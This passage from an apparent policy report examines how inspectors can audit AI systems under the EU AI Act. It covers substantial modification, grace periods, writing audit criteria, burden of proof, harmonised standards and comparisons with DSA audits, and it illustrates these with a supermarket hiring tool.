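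The inspector can therefore use documents to check whether the chain met the Act's requirements to assign a reviewer, train that person, permit them to override the tool and keep the logs. The stop control and the override need a live test, which should give a clear result because each either works or doesn't. Checking whether the reviewer understands the tool takes at least an interview, and there is no agreed standard for how much a reviewer has to know. A planted-error test can measure the reviewer's vigilance, but inspectors have no agreed figure to compare the result with.

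Awareness of automation bias is the hardest to assess, because knowing about the bias doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will resist it. The reviewer could explain it perfectly in an interview and still confirm six wrongful rejections the same day.

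## Deciding whether a change is a substantial modification

A planted-error test shows how the hiring tool and its reviewers performed in the week of the test. If the software company installs a new version the following Monday, the inspector has to work out whether the results still apply. The company has the same problem with its conformity assessment, which covers the version it first sold. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change big enough to require a new assessment.

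Two changes to the supermarket's tool might be substantial modifications. The software company's March update changed how the tool treats gaps in employment, and the chain set the tool to weigh weekend availability heavily.

### The steps in Article 3(23)

The definition in Article 3(23), as Schnurr sets it out, gives an inspector four questions:

1. Has anyone changed the system since it went on the market or into service?
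2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment?
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight?
4. Does the change modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed?

A change is a substantial modification if it is unplanned and either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Planned changes don't count if they stay within the limits the provider assessed.

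The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. The software company does this assessment if it made the change. If the supermarket chain made it, the chain becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) and has to assess software that another company wrote.

Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that keep learning after their sale. Changes to such a system aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. Auditors could disagree about whether a tool that someone retrains once a year "continues to learn", but that shouldn't matter much, because the definition already excludes planned changes to any system.

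Checking for a plan looks easy, since the inspector only has to read a dated document. The difficulty is how specific the plan has to be. A software company could plan the same update in two ways:

- "The model will be updated periodically."
- "We will retrain the model every January on the previous year's applications, and release it only if accuracy on our fixed test set stays above 85% and every group's impact ratio stays above 0.85."

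A vague plan for future changes probably fails, because Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of predetermined changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant. But many plans will fall between vague and detailed. Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who carries the burden of reassessment later. A provider that defines the scope broadly should have more to test before the first sale and fewer new assessments afterwards. No outsider has to approve a recruitment tool's plan before the product goes on sale.

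The word "affected" is harder to apply. On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system stops meeting a requirement. Only unlawful systems would then need a new assessment, and the provider would have to do most of that assessment to find out whether it was needed. On a wide reading, any change in how well the system meets a requirement counts, even an improvement. Suppose the chain lowers the tool's cut-off score from 70 to 60. At 70, 40 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women pass, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.75. At 60, 100 men and 90 women pass, and the ratio rises to 0.90. The tool has become fairer by this measure, but on the wide reading the change may make the chain its provider.

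Schnurr suggests a threshold between the two. Guidelines could cover new functions that add risk, and changes that "significantly" affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. An inspector could judge significance by checking whether the original test results still describe the system. If they don't, somebody needs to test it again, whether it got better or worse.

### Changes to a recruitment tool

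Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys an applicant-ranking tool, which the vendor assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using the tool for promotions too, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor didn't anticipate these changes. Promotion is a separate use on the high-risk list, and the vendor never tested the tool on staff records.

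Schnurr then varies the case so that only one thing changes at a time, and leaves the results open. They would probably come out like this:

| Change | Did the vendor plan it? | Does it affect compliance? | Does it modify the purpose? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Only if the assessment covers other jobs | Possibly, since nobody tested it on them | Unclear | List of vacancies |
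| HR retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | If the plan covers retraining | If results shift between groups | No | Training records, both versions |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | If the vendor assessed those settings | Possibly | No | Settings log |
| The vendor swaps the underlying language model | If the plan covers it | Very likely, if accuracy changes a lot | No | Version records |

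Using the tool for more jobs is hard to classify because the software itself hasn't changed. If the retailer ranks accountants with it, one inspector could conclude that there has been no "change to an AI system". Another could conclude that the tool's purpose has changed, because the vendor assessed it for shop jobs. Schnurr finds it safe to assume that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification, but considers expansion within a single listed use ambiguous. The inspector may not need to settle this, because if the instructions for use limit the tool to shop jobs, the retailer has broken its duties as a deployer either way.

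It is similarly unclear whether a change in staffing alone counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr lists changes to human oversight among the changes that could alter a system's risks. If the supermarket chain raises its reviewer's caseload from 200 to 400, the software company's assumptions about oversight may no longer hold, even though the code is the same.

Retraining a tool once may do little, but small changes add up. If the impact ratio for women is 0.94 when the vendor assesses the tool, and each retraining lowers it by 0.02, no single update looks significant, but after five the ratio is 0.84. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, while acknowledging the extra burden. It would take less work to compare each new version with the one the vendor originally assessed, instead of with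 the previous one. That only works if the vendor has kept the assessed version, so an inspector should ask for it early.

A vendor that provides an interface for changing the weights can hardly deny foreseeing that customers would use it, but it may not have foreseen every setting. If it tested the tool with weekend availability counting for up to 30%, a chain that sets 20% is using the tool as assessed, but a chain that sets 60% is not. The vendor could prevent unassessed settings by limiting the slider to the range it tested. If it tested only the default settings, every customer who moves the slider may be making an unassessed change, and some may have become providers without knowing it.

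A model swap is difficult to plan in detail because the vendor can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The vendor can still plan the test by choosing a fixed set of applications, setting a minimum accuracy and a maximum difference between groups, and promising to use the old model until the new one passes. It may be unable to keep that promise if its supplier withdraws the old model.

It can also be unclear when a change takes place. Vendors often send a small share of real cases to a new version to compare it with the old one. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 has separate rules for such tests of high-risk systems, including a testing plan, registration and informed consent. Schnurr notes that if a vendor simply routes 5% of applicants to the new version, this could count either as research or as deployment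 of a modified system. Deployment seems the better description if the new version can reject those applicants.

The March update is easier to classify. In this example, the tool now deducts ten points for any gap of more than a year, and the software company's plan doesn't mention such a change. The tool's purpose is still to rank applicants, so the classification depends on whether the update affects compliance. The inspector can run 500 old applications through the February and April versions and compare the shortlists. If 40 people drop off the shortlist and 30 of them are women returning from parental leave, the original bias test results no longer apply, and the company should do a new assessment. If only three people swap places near the bottom, it probably doesn't need to.

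### A hospital where one update affects four systems

A system can also get worse because somebody improved a different one. Schnurr describes a hospital that has connected four systems from different vendors:

| System | What it does | What it uses from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days | Nothing |
| B | Suggests anaesthetic doses during surgery | A's risk rating |
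| C | Warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates | A's risk class, which sets how sensitive the alarm is |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of deterioration |

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated their systems with A's old scores.

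Suppose System C uses a sensitive alarm for patients whom System A puts at 10% risk or more, and before the update that was 200 patients out of 1,000. System A had been overestimating the risk for elderly people, and after the update it puts only 140 patients at 10% or more. The other 60 now get a less sensitive alarm, so nurses may learn of a problem later than they would have before. System A's estimates have improved, but System C's vendor had chosen the alarm settings to suit the old ones, and the overestimates may have been protecting those 60 patients.

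The definition doesn't cover this because System A's vendor planned its change and System C's vendor didn't make one. Schnurr concludes that it is not obvious where to locate the modification or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital.

An inspector can still measure the effect by running last month's patient records through System C twice, once with A's old scores and once with its new ones, and counting the late warnings each time. The better legal basis is probably Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems in use and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. C's vendor could be at fault for failing to notice the problem, though it may not know that A has changed. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, published by the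 Council of the European Union. The Commission could use that guidance to make vendors of connected systems warn each other.

Even a single system can be hard to judge from one measurement. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that the provider retrains every night for about a month during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider also adds fairness constraints, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the system's explanations for different patients become too similar to be useful. The provider insists it is the same system, and many clinicians disagree.

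Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements it has to meet and the level at which it meets them. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario doesn't present it as a validated procedure. It gives auditors a useful list of what to compare, but "the same level" needs a tolerance, or every retraining would produce a new system. Ferrario would also combine the requirements into one overall score, which could hide a decline in one of them. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.94 and a fairness measure falls from 0.90 to 0.86, their average is still 0.90, so auditors should check each requirement separately.

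### Older tests for modified products

Regulators of physical products and medical software have much longer experience of deciding when a change matters. The EU's "Blue Guide", a European Commission notice on product rules, treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Schnurr's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures.

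The need for new protective measures is a helpful sign because it is often documented. If the March release notes advised recruiters to double-check applicants with career breaks, the software company would have acknowledged a new risk. The Blue Guide is also less likely than Article 3(23) to treat improvements as substantial modifications, since it requires a risk to increase or change in kind. Lowering the cut-off to 60 probably wouldn't count as one, at least if bias were the only hazard. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, so auditors again have to decide what "affect" means.

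The Blue Guide also limits the work a new assessment requires, because a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification didn't affect. If the same applies under the AI Act, the March update would require new bias and accuracy tests but not a new test of the stop button. This weakens the argument that a low threshold would create too much paperwork for vendors, though the argument may still hold for a company that releases an update every two weeks.

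For medical devices, MDCG 2020-3, guidance from an EU coordination group of national authorities, has a flowchart for deciding whether a software change is significant, with examples of changes that are and aren't. A change is significant if, for instance, an algorithm replaces an input from the user or the software gains a new diagnostic feature. Fixing a bug usually isn't. An inspector can follow much of the chart using release notes and design files. It works best for features, which are either present or absent. Retraining adds no feature, so the inspector would have to decide whether a model with new parameters is a changed algorithm.

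The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. Other changes may still need one under the usual rules.

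| Test | What makes a change count | What an inspector can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | A new hazard or a higher risk outside the original risk assessment | The risk assessment and any new protective measures | How much more risk is enough |
| MDCG 2020-3 | A "significant" answer on the flowchart | Release notes, design files | Whether retraining changes the algorithm |
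| FDA change plans | The change falls outside the authorised plan | The plan and the results of the tests it requires | Little for planned changes, more for others |

The FDA's approach should produce the most agreement between inspectors, because someone outside the company approves the tests and limits before the change is made. The EU definition also relies on a plan, but the software company approves its own. But the FDA's approach requires staff to read every plan, and no authority in the EU does that for recruitment tools.

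The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. The European Commission interpreted that definition in draft guidance, which Schnurr recommends as a model. The draft listed factors such as whether an update opens new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely. The final version came out on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes it as non-binding, with flowcharts and 67 practical examples across all its topics.

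As of early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have published even a draft of its guidelines on modification under the AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November, reports a consultation on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments but mentions no guidelines on modification. Article 96 requires the Commission to write them but sets no deadline. Technical standards may help sooner. European Parliament Research notes that one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, while the rest are still in development. The Act's quality management duty includes procedures for handling modifications, so an inspector can at least expect the software company to have a procedure for changes like the March update.

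### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator of such a change. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

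Take a model that its maker trained with 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Engineers estimate the computation for training as roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model has 200 billion parameters and the software company fine-tunes it on 5 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each, the modification takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10²¹ operations.

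That is 0.06% of the original training. The company would need nearly 2.8 billion CVs to reach the threshold.

Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 96 days to reach 3.3 × 10²⁴, and nobody can easily hide a computing bill of that size. The original model's total is harder to get because developers often keep it secret. For modifiers who can't find or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. In this example, the substitute gives the same threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a modifier who didn't know the total would use a threshold ten times lower than one who did.

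The rule misses changes that take little or no training. Someone can fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the original computation. Connecting the model to new tools or rewriting its prompt takes no training, so companies can make these changes without reaching the threshold. The rule also covers some changes that add very little risk. For example, a company could use 40% of the original computation to teach a model Estonian and Latvian.

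The threshold may also change, since Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) expects the guidelines to change with the technology. The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

An inspector shouldn't apply the one-third rule to the hiring tool, because the rule covers models and the tool is a system. The software company doesn't take on a model provider's duties, because its fine-tuning used 0.06% of the compute used to train the original model. But the fine-tuning could still change how the tool ranks women, which could be a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

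### "Significant changes in their designs"

The grace period for systems already on the market depends on a different phrase. Under Article 111(2), it ends if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" once the high-risk duties apply. Those duties apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, so if the company released the March update in 2027, it can't end the grace period, however many applicants it moved. The same update in March 2028 could bring the tool under the high-risk rules for the first time.

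Recital 177 of the Act describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is hard to apply to older tools because Article 3(23) compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, which an older tool may never have had. An inspector would then have to reconstruct a starting point from design documents and old sales material. The recital also covers changes of intended purpose, while Article 111(2), which sets the grace period for older systems, mentions only changes in design. If a company started using an old hiring tool for promotions without altering the software, the recital would support ending the grace period, but the article's wording might not.

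MDCG 2020-3 would be a good model for guidance here. It covers devices with certificates under older EU law, which can stay on the market during a transition period if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. Medical regulators therefore had to interpret nearly the same words for the same reason.

The grace period also extends to later units of the "same type and model", and Ferrario argues that the Act itself provides no auditable test for when two stand-alone systems count as the same. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers airports two face recognition systems built on the same open-source models. The buyers consider them equivalent, but the vendor insists that the faster one is a different product, because it charges more for it. Article 111(2) would give the vendor the opposite incentive. A company that sold one hiring tool in November 2027 would want every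 version it sells in 2028 to count as the same model.

The grace period could also discourage repairs. If the software company finds in 2028 that its old tool treats people with career breaks unfairly, a thorough redesign might bring the tool under the Act, while leaving it alone would not. Doing nothing is also risky, because discrimination law still applies. To tell how far the design has changed, the inspector will need a copy of the tool as it stood on 1 December 2027, so it would be sensible to ask vendors before then to keep one.

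## Writing audit criteria when the law gives none

An inspector with copies of the old and new versions can measure almost anything about the hiring tool, but the AI Act rarely gives a figure to compare the result with. Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose the inspector finds that the tool overlooks 7% of the forklift licences that applicants mention. Somebody has to turn the legal phrase into audit criteria before anyone can judge whether that level of accuracy is appropriate, or whether reading licences correctly is even the kind of accuracy that matters.

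### From a legal phrase to a conclusion

Splitting the law into single duties is a helpful first step. Schnitzer and colleagues used the verbs "shall", "must" and "may" to find where one duty ends and the next begins, which gave them 111 statements. They dropped 24 that only permitted something, introduced a list, stated that the other articles apply, or were addressed to bodies such as the European Commission. This left 87 requirements. Anyone who follows the same rules should end up with the same list, but it will still contain the vague word "appropriate".

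The most detailed published method for the next step comes from Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They borrow from financial auditing and call their method a criterion audit. Each criterion has to allow an unambiguous opinion based on evidence the auditor can get. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and who uses it.
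2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching the company rerun a bias calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report showing which criteria the system met, the outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

In this version, the company tests the system and the auditor judges the quality of the testing. Lam and colleagues think this helps independence, because auditors who run their own tests may not judge them impartially. They accept that direct testing by the auditor may better prevent rubber-stamping. For the hiring tool, an inspector who can obtain a working copy should run at least a few tests, since a company that picks its own test data can pick CVs that the tool handles easily.

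They then apply the method to New York City's hiring law and arrive at 14 criteria: eight on the bias calculation, three on governance and three on risk assessment. Some are much easier to apply than others:

| Criterion, in short | Evidence | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The company discloses impact ratios for all disfavoured groups | The results table | Yes, by counting the groups |
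| The company defines a "positive outcome" for applicants | A written definition and the reason for it | Yes on whether it exists, less often on whether it is the right one |
| Someone accountable for bias risks carries out defined duties | Job description, minutes, interviews | Usually |
| The risk assessment shows "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks" | The assessment, an interview with its authors | Often not |

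The last criterion has the same fault as the law, because it leaves the auditor to decide what "appropriate" and "relevant" mean. Lam and colleagues rely on training and professional judgement for this, and they admit that auditors currently learn to make these decisions mostly on the job.

Using the criteria together can also lead auditors to raise questions they might never consider with only the city's formula. For example, if the risk assessment reveals that recruiters mostly contact applicants on the first page of results, the auditor who checks the bias calculation should ask whether it measures who reaches the first page, instead of who scores above the median.

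New York's law requires only the bias calculation. Lam and colleagues added the governance and risk criteria because they doubt that a calculation is reliable if nobody at the company is responsible for it. That is sensible, but a company could comply with the law and still fail their audit, then pass a rival's audit that checks only the calculation. They warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor. All of them work for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in their criteria becoming the norm.

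For the hiring tool's accuracy, an auditor could write at least three criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The software company has set an accuracy target | Technical documentation | Whether the target is any good, since 50% would pass |
| The company tested the tool on applications like the ones it handles in use | Test plan, sample of the data | Whether the results were good enough |
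| The tool overlooks at most 5% of the licences that CVs mention | A test on CVs with known licences | Whether 5% is the right limit, and whether other errors matter more |

The auditor can apply all three, but only the last can detect a bad tool. It is also the furthest from the text of the law. The auditor supplied the 5%, so a company that fails could fairly ask where it came from.

Punzi and colleagues provide questions meant to prompt reflection among developers, but don't turn them into audit criteria. Such questions help a company find gaps in its files, but they have no wrong answers, so an inspector can't fail anyone with them. An auditor may be unable to apply even a good criterion if the software company can't get the information it needs about the language model it licenses. In that situation, financial auditors can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which explains why they can't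 give an opinion. AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent, so an auditor who can only choose "pass" or "fail" has to guess.

### Who has to prove it

Even with an agreed limit of 5%, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test. The test starts from an assumption, such as "this system complies", which they liken to a legal presumption. Whoever wants to reject the assumption has to produce enough evidence against it.

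An auditor might test a tool on 200 CVs that each mention a forklift licence, and accept a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the starting assumption. A tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss ten licences on average, though the number would vary by chance.

| Licences missed out of 200 | If the authority must prove a violation | If the company must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Pass | Pass |
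| 5 to 15 | Pass | Fail |
| 16 or more | Fail | Fail |

The tool in the example missed 14, or 7%. A tool exactly at the limit would miss 14 or more about 13% of the time, so an authority couldn't confidently rule out bad luck. The company couldn't show that its tool was within the limit either. Two auditors could therefore agree on the criterion, the evidence and the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions.

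With a larger sample of 2,000 CVs, the range in which the burden of proof matters shrinks from 2.5–7.5% to roughly 4.2–5.8%. A court wouldn't apply the burden of proof this mechanically, but an auditor should at least state in advance which side has to prove what.

### What the EU's harmonised standards will settle

Under the AI Act, a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements, and public authorities then have to prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act.

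The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and risk management. As of early December 2026, it has cited one standard, EN 18286, on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. An inspector can use this framework to check whether the software company has a procedure for testing updates and whether it followed that procedure in March. But a company can follow an excellent procedure and still sell a tool that misses 7% of licences.

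The scope of the presumption is also unclear. In its request for standards, the European Commission says the presumption covers Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, on the provider's quality management. An inspector shown a certificate for EN 18286 should therefore read the standard's annex and the Commission's decision before presuming anything about accuracy or oversight.

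The remaining standards probably won't contain a number for "appropriate" accuracy in hiring tools. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that general AI standards can prescribe methods, processes and evidence, but can't set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. They want a separate profile for each sector to set the thresholds. None of the ten areas in the Commission's request is a sector, so a recruitment profile would need further work that nobody seems to have commissioned. Their argument is about what general standards can do, not how many thresholds the current drafts contain, but it fits how the Act is written. Schnitzer and colleagues found that all 18 requirements in the Act's article on risk management concern process.

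A standard without thresholds could still make auditors agree more often. A language model may score the same CV differently on two runs, so one laboratory might count 13 missed licences and another 15. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should specify how to vary the test conditions, how to report the spread of results and how stable a measured property has to be, rather than demand identical outputs. The laboratories' figures would then be comparable, and the company and the inspector would disagree only about the limit on missed licences.

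Lam and colleagues also want audit criteria to be public, so that readers can see what a pass means. European standards usually cost money, but in a March 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

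### Certifying the company or testing the tool

The software company may offer the inspector a different certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates, such as the competence of their auditors. This makes two certifiers more likely to treat the same company alike. Neither standard requires the certifier to test whether a hiring tool ranks people fairly.

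ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't match the AI Act's quality management duty either. The European Commission says it asked for a separate standard, EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions differ from the Act's. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared the two for a webinar and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but a company can choose which controls apply to it.

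| Check | What the auditor examines | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification firm | Whether any particular client manages AI well |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | Whether it meets the AI Act, and whether the tool works |
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management for the AI Act | Whether the tool works |
| Product test | The tool | Whether the next version will work |

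An inspector shouldn't dismiss the management certificate, because a company with no procedures is more likely to ship a bad update. It would be worth asking for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the company left out, since the certificate might cover the company's customer-service chatbot but not the hiring tool.

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers something more practical. In December 2025 it published a set of guides based on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised pilot in which companies try to apply the rules to their own systems. The guides go through the Act's high-risk requirements one at a time and come with checklists. An inspector can use them as a list of documents to request and questions to ask, and can expect different companies to answer in roughly the same order. But the guides aren't binding, and they create no presumption of conformity,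 so a company that ticks every box hasn't proved that it complied. Because they cover every kind of high-risk system, they also can't set thresholds for a particular one, such as how many forklift licences a hiring tool may miss.

### Audits of large online platforms

The closest large-scale precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Cen and Alur note that the same auditor can't serve for more than ten consecutive years, and that platforms violating the DSA face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Platforms must publish the audit reports, and the first appeared in late 2024.

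DSA auditors have the same problem that AI Act inspectors will have. The DSA requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks and to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but it doesn't define "timely".

The European Commission's detailed rules for the audits deal with this partly by procedure. As Lam and colleagues describe them, the auditor has to analyse three risks before choosing methods: that the platform will break a duty because of what it does, that its internal controls will miss the problem, and that the auditor will miss it. The auditor then gives one of three conclusions, "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor can't reach an opinion, the report has to explain why. On this point the rules are better than New York's law, which doesn't require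 an audit to have an outcome.

The rules also require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who finds that the platform complied, but has remarks about those benchmarks, gives a conclusion of "positive with comments". So the audit tends to start from the platform's own reading of a vague term, and the auditor can object to that reading without failing the platform.

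This makes conclusions about different platforms hard to compare. Imagine two platforms with different benchmarks for "timely":

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own benchmark | 95% of reports within 24 hours | 95% of reports within seven days |
| What it achieved | 90% within 24 hours | 99% within seven days, 20% within 24 hours |
| Conclusion if the auditor adopts the benchmark | Possibly negative | Positive |

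Platform A answers far more people within a day but gets the worse audit result. If the auditors wrote one benchmark for both, say 80% within 48 hours, Platform A would pass and Platform B might not. An auditor could defend the different benchmarks if Platform B's reports were much harder to assess legally, but would need to explain this in the audit report.

Anyone comparing published DSA audits therefore needs to check how each auditor defined the same term before comparing their conclusions. If the definitions differ, a difference between "positive" and "negative" may reflect differences in what the platforms themselves had promised. Auditors could report the underlying figure alongside the conclusion so that readers can apply their own benchmarks.

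### When the company wrote the criterion

The makers of the most advanced AI models write much of the document against which others audit them. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI write a safety and security framework describing how they will manage the most serious risks. Following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards can do.

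The code specifies some of what a framework must contain. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, interprets the part about who at a company is responsible for risk. The company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

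An auditor can check much of this, such as whether the framework names someone for each of the four responsibilities. Minutes can show whether that person did anything. It is harder to judge whether the resources are "appropriate", though if a risk team asked for 1,000 hours of computing time and got 50, that would be a strong sign that they aren't. Two auditors could interview the same 30 employees and disagree about whether the culture is healthy. DG CNECT concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, where it sees the greatest need for clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The checklist is valuable because someone outside the company wrote it.

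Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody has carried out one of these audits yet, but an auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework will soon face an incentive problem.

Suppose two developers each release a model:

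- Developer A's framework promises to finish testing for dangerous capabilities at least 14 days before release. It finishes 12 days before.
- Developer B's framework promises "adequate testing before release". It finishes the day before.

On a strict reading, Developer A fails and Developer B passes, although Developer A left more time to act on the results. If auditors always read frameworks this strictly, lawyers will advise developers to remove the numbers from them. A developer could also rewrite its framework shortly before the audit, so the auditor should check each release against the version in force on the day of that release.

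An auditor in this position can certify that the company published a framework, that the framework covers the topics the law requires, and that the company did what it promised. These findings are worthwhile because a company that promised to test and didn't has misled the public, and internal records are often the only way to find out. But the findings don't show that the model is safe or that the promises were sufficient. To judge the promises, the auditor needs a criterion from outside the company, such as a statute, a standard or the practice of other developers.

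The auditor can at least avoid treating a vague requirement as one that the company has met. For Developer B, the auditor should conclude that the framework gives no criterion for "adequate testing", so they can't confirm that the company met the requirement. The report could then list the facts, including that testing ended one day before release. Developer A's report would record a missed deadline of two days. Readers of both reports would be unlikely to conclude that Developer B had been more careful.

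The same approach would work for the hiring tool. If the software company's documents promise "high accuracy", the inspector can record that the promise can't be measured, publish the 7% figure and name whoever chose the 5% limit. The company could still dispute the limit, but it would have to argue about forklift licences instead of the meaning of "appropriate".

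## Who decides when a term is vague

The software company has to decide what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means before it sells the hiring tool. An inspector may disagree, but perhaps not until two years later, after 50,000 people have applied. Vagueness gives a company more power if the company classifies its own product first, holds most of the evidence and seldom faces a review. It has power only in the sense that applicants have to live with its reading of the law until somebody overturns it. Vague laws don't always favour companies, because an authority can also surprise a company with a strict reading.

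### What the provider chooses first

Before any authority sees the hiring tool, its provider states the intended purpose, decides whether to claim an exemption, and sets the scope of the first conformity assessment.

The European Commission expects a provider's description of a system's purpose to cover what the system can do and to leave no ambiguity about its scope. But a provider can describe the purpose clearly and still choose a narrow one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that providers have an incentive to be "unimaginative" about what customers will do with a system. A narrow purpose leaves less to test, and a customer who goes beyond it may become the provider.

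Suppose the software company specifies that its tool is for "ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs", although half its customers also hire drivers. It tests the tool only on shop jobs and leaves testing for other jobs to its customers. Article 9 of the AI Act limits this strategy because it also requires the provider to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If ten customers have asked the company's help desk about drivers' CVs, the company can hardly call that use unforeseeable, but the inspector would have to find those messages.

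Schnurr notes that once a provider classifies a listed system as not high-risk, the rules on substantial modification and on real-world testing of high-risk systems no longer apply to it. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, also covers only high-risk systems. So if a provider argues in a memo that its tool performs a "preparatory task", that can determine whether next year's update needs an assessment and whether a rejected applicant can demand an explanation under the Act.

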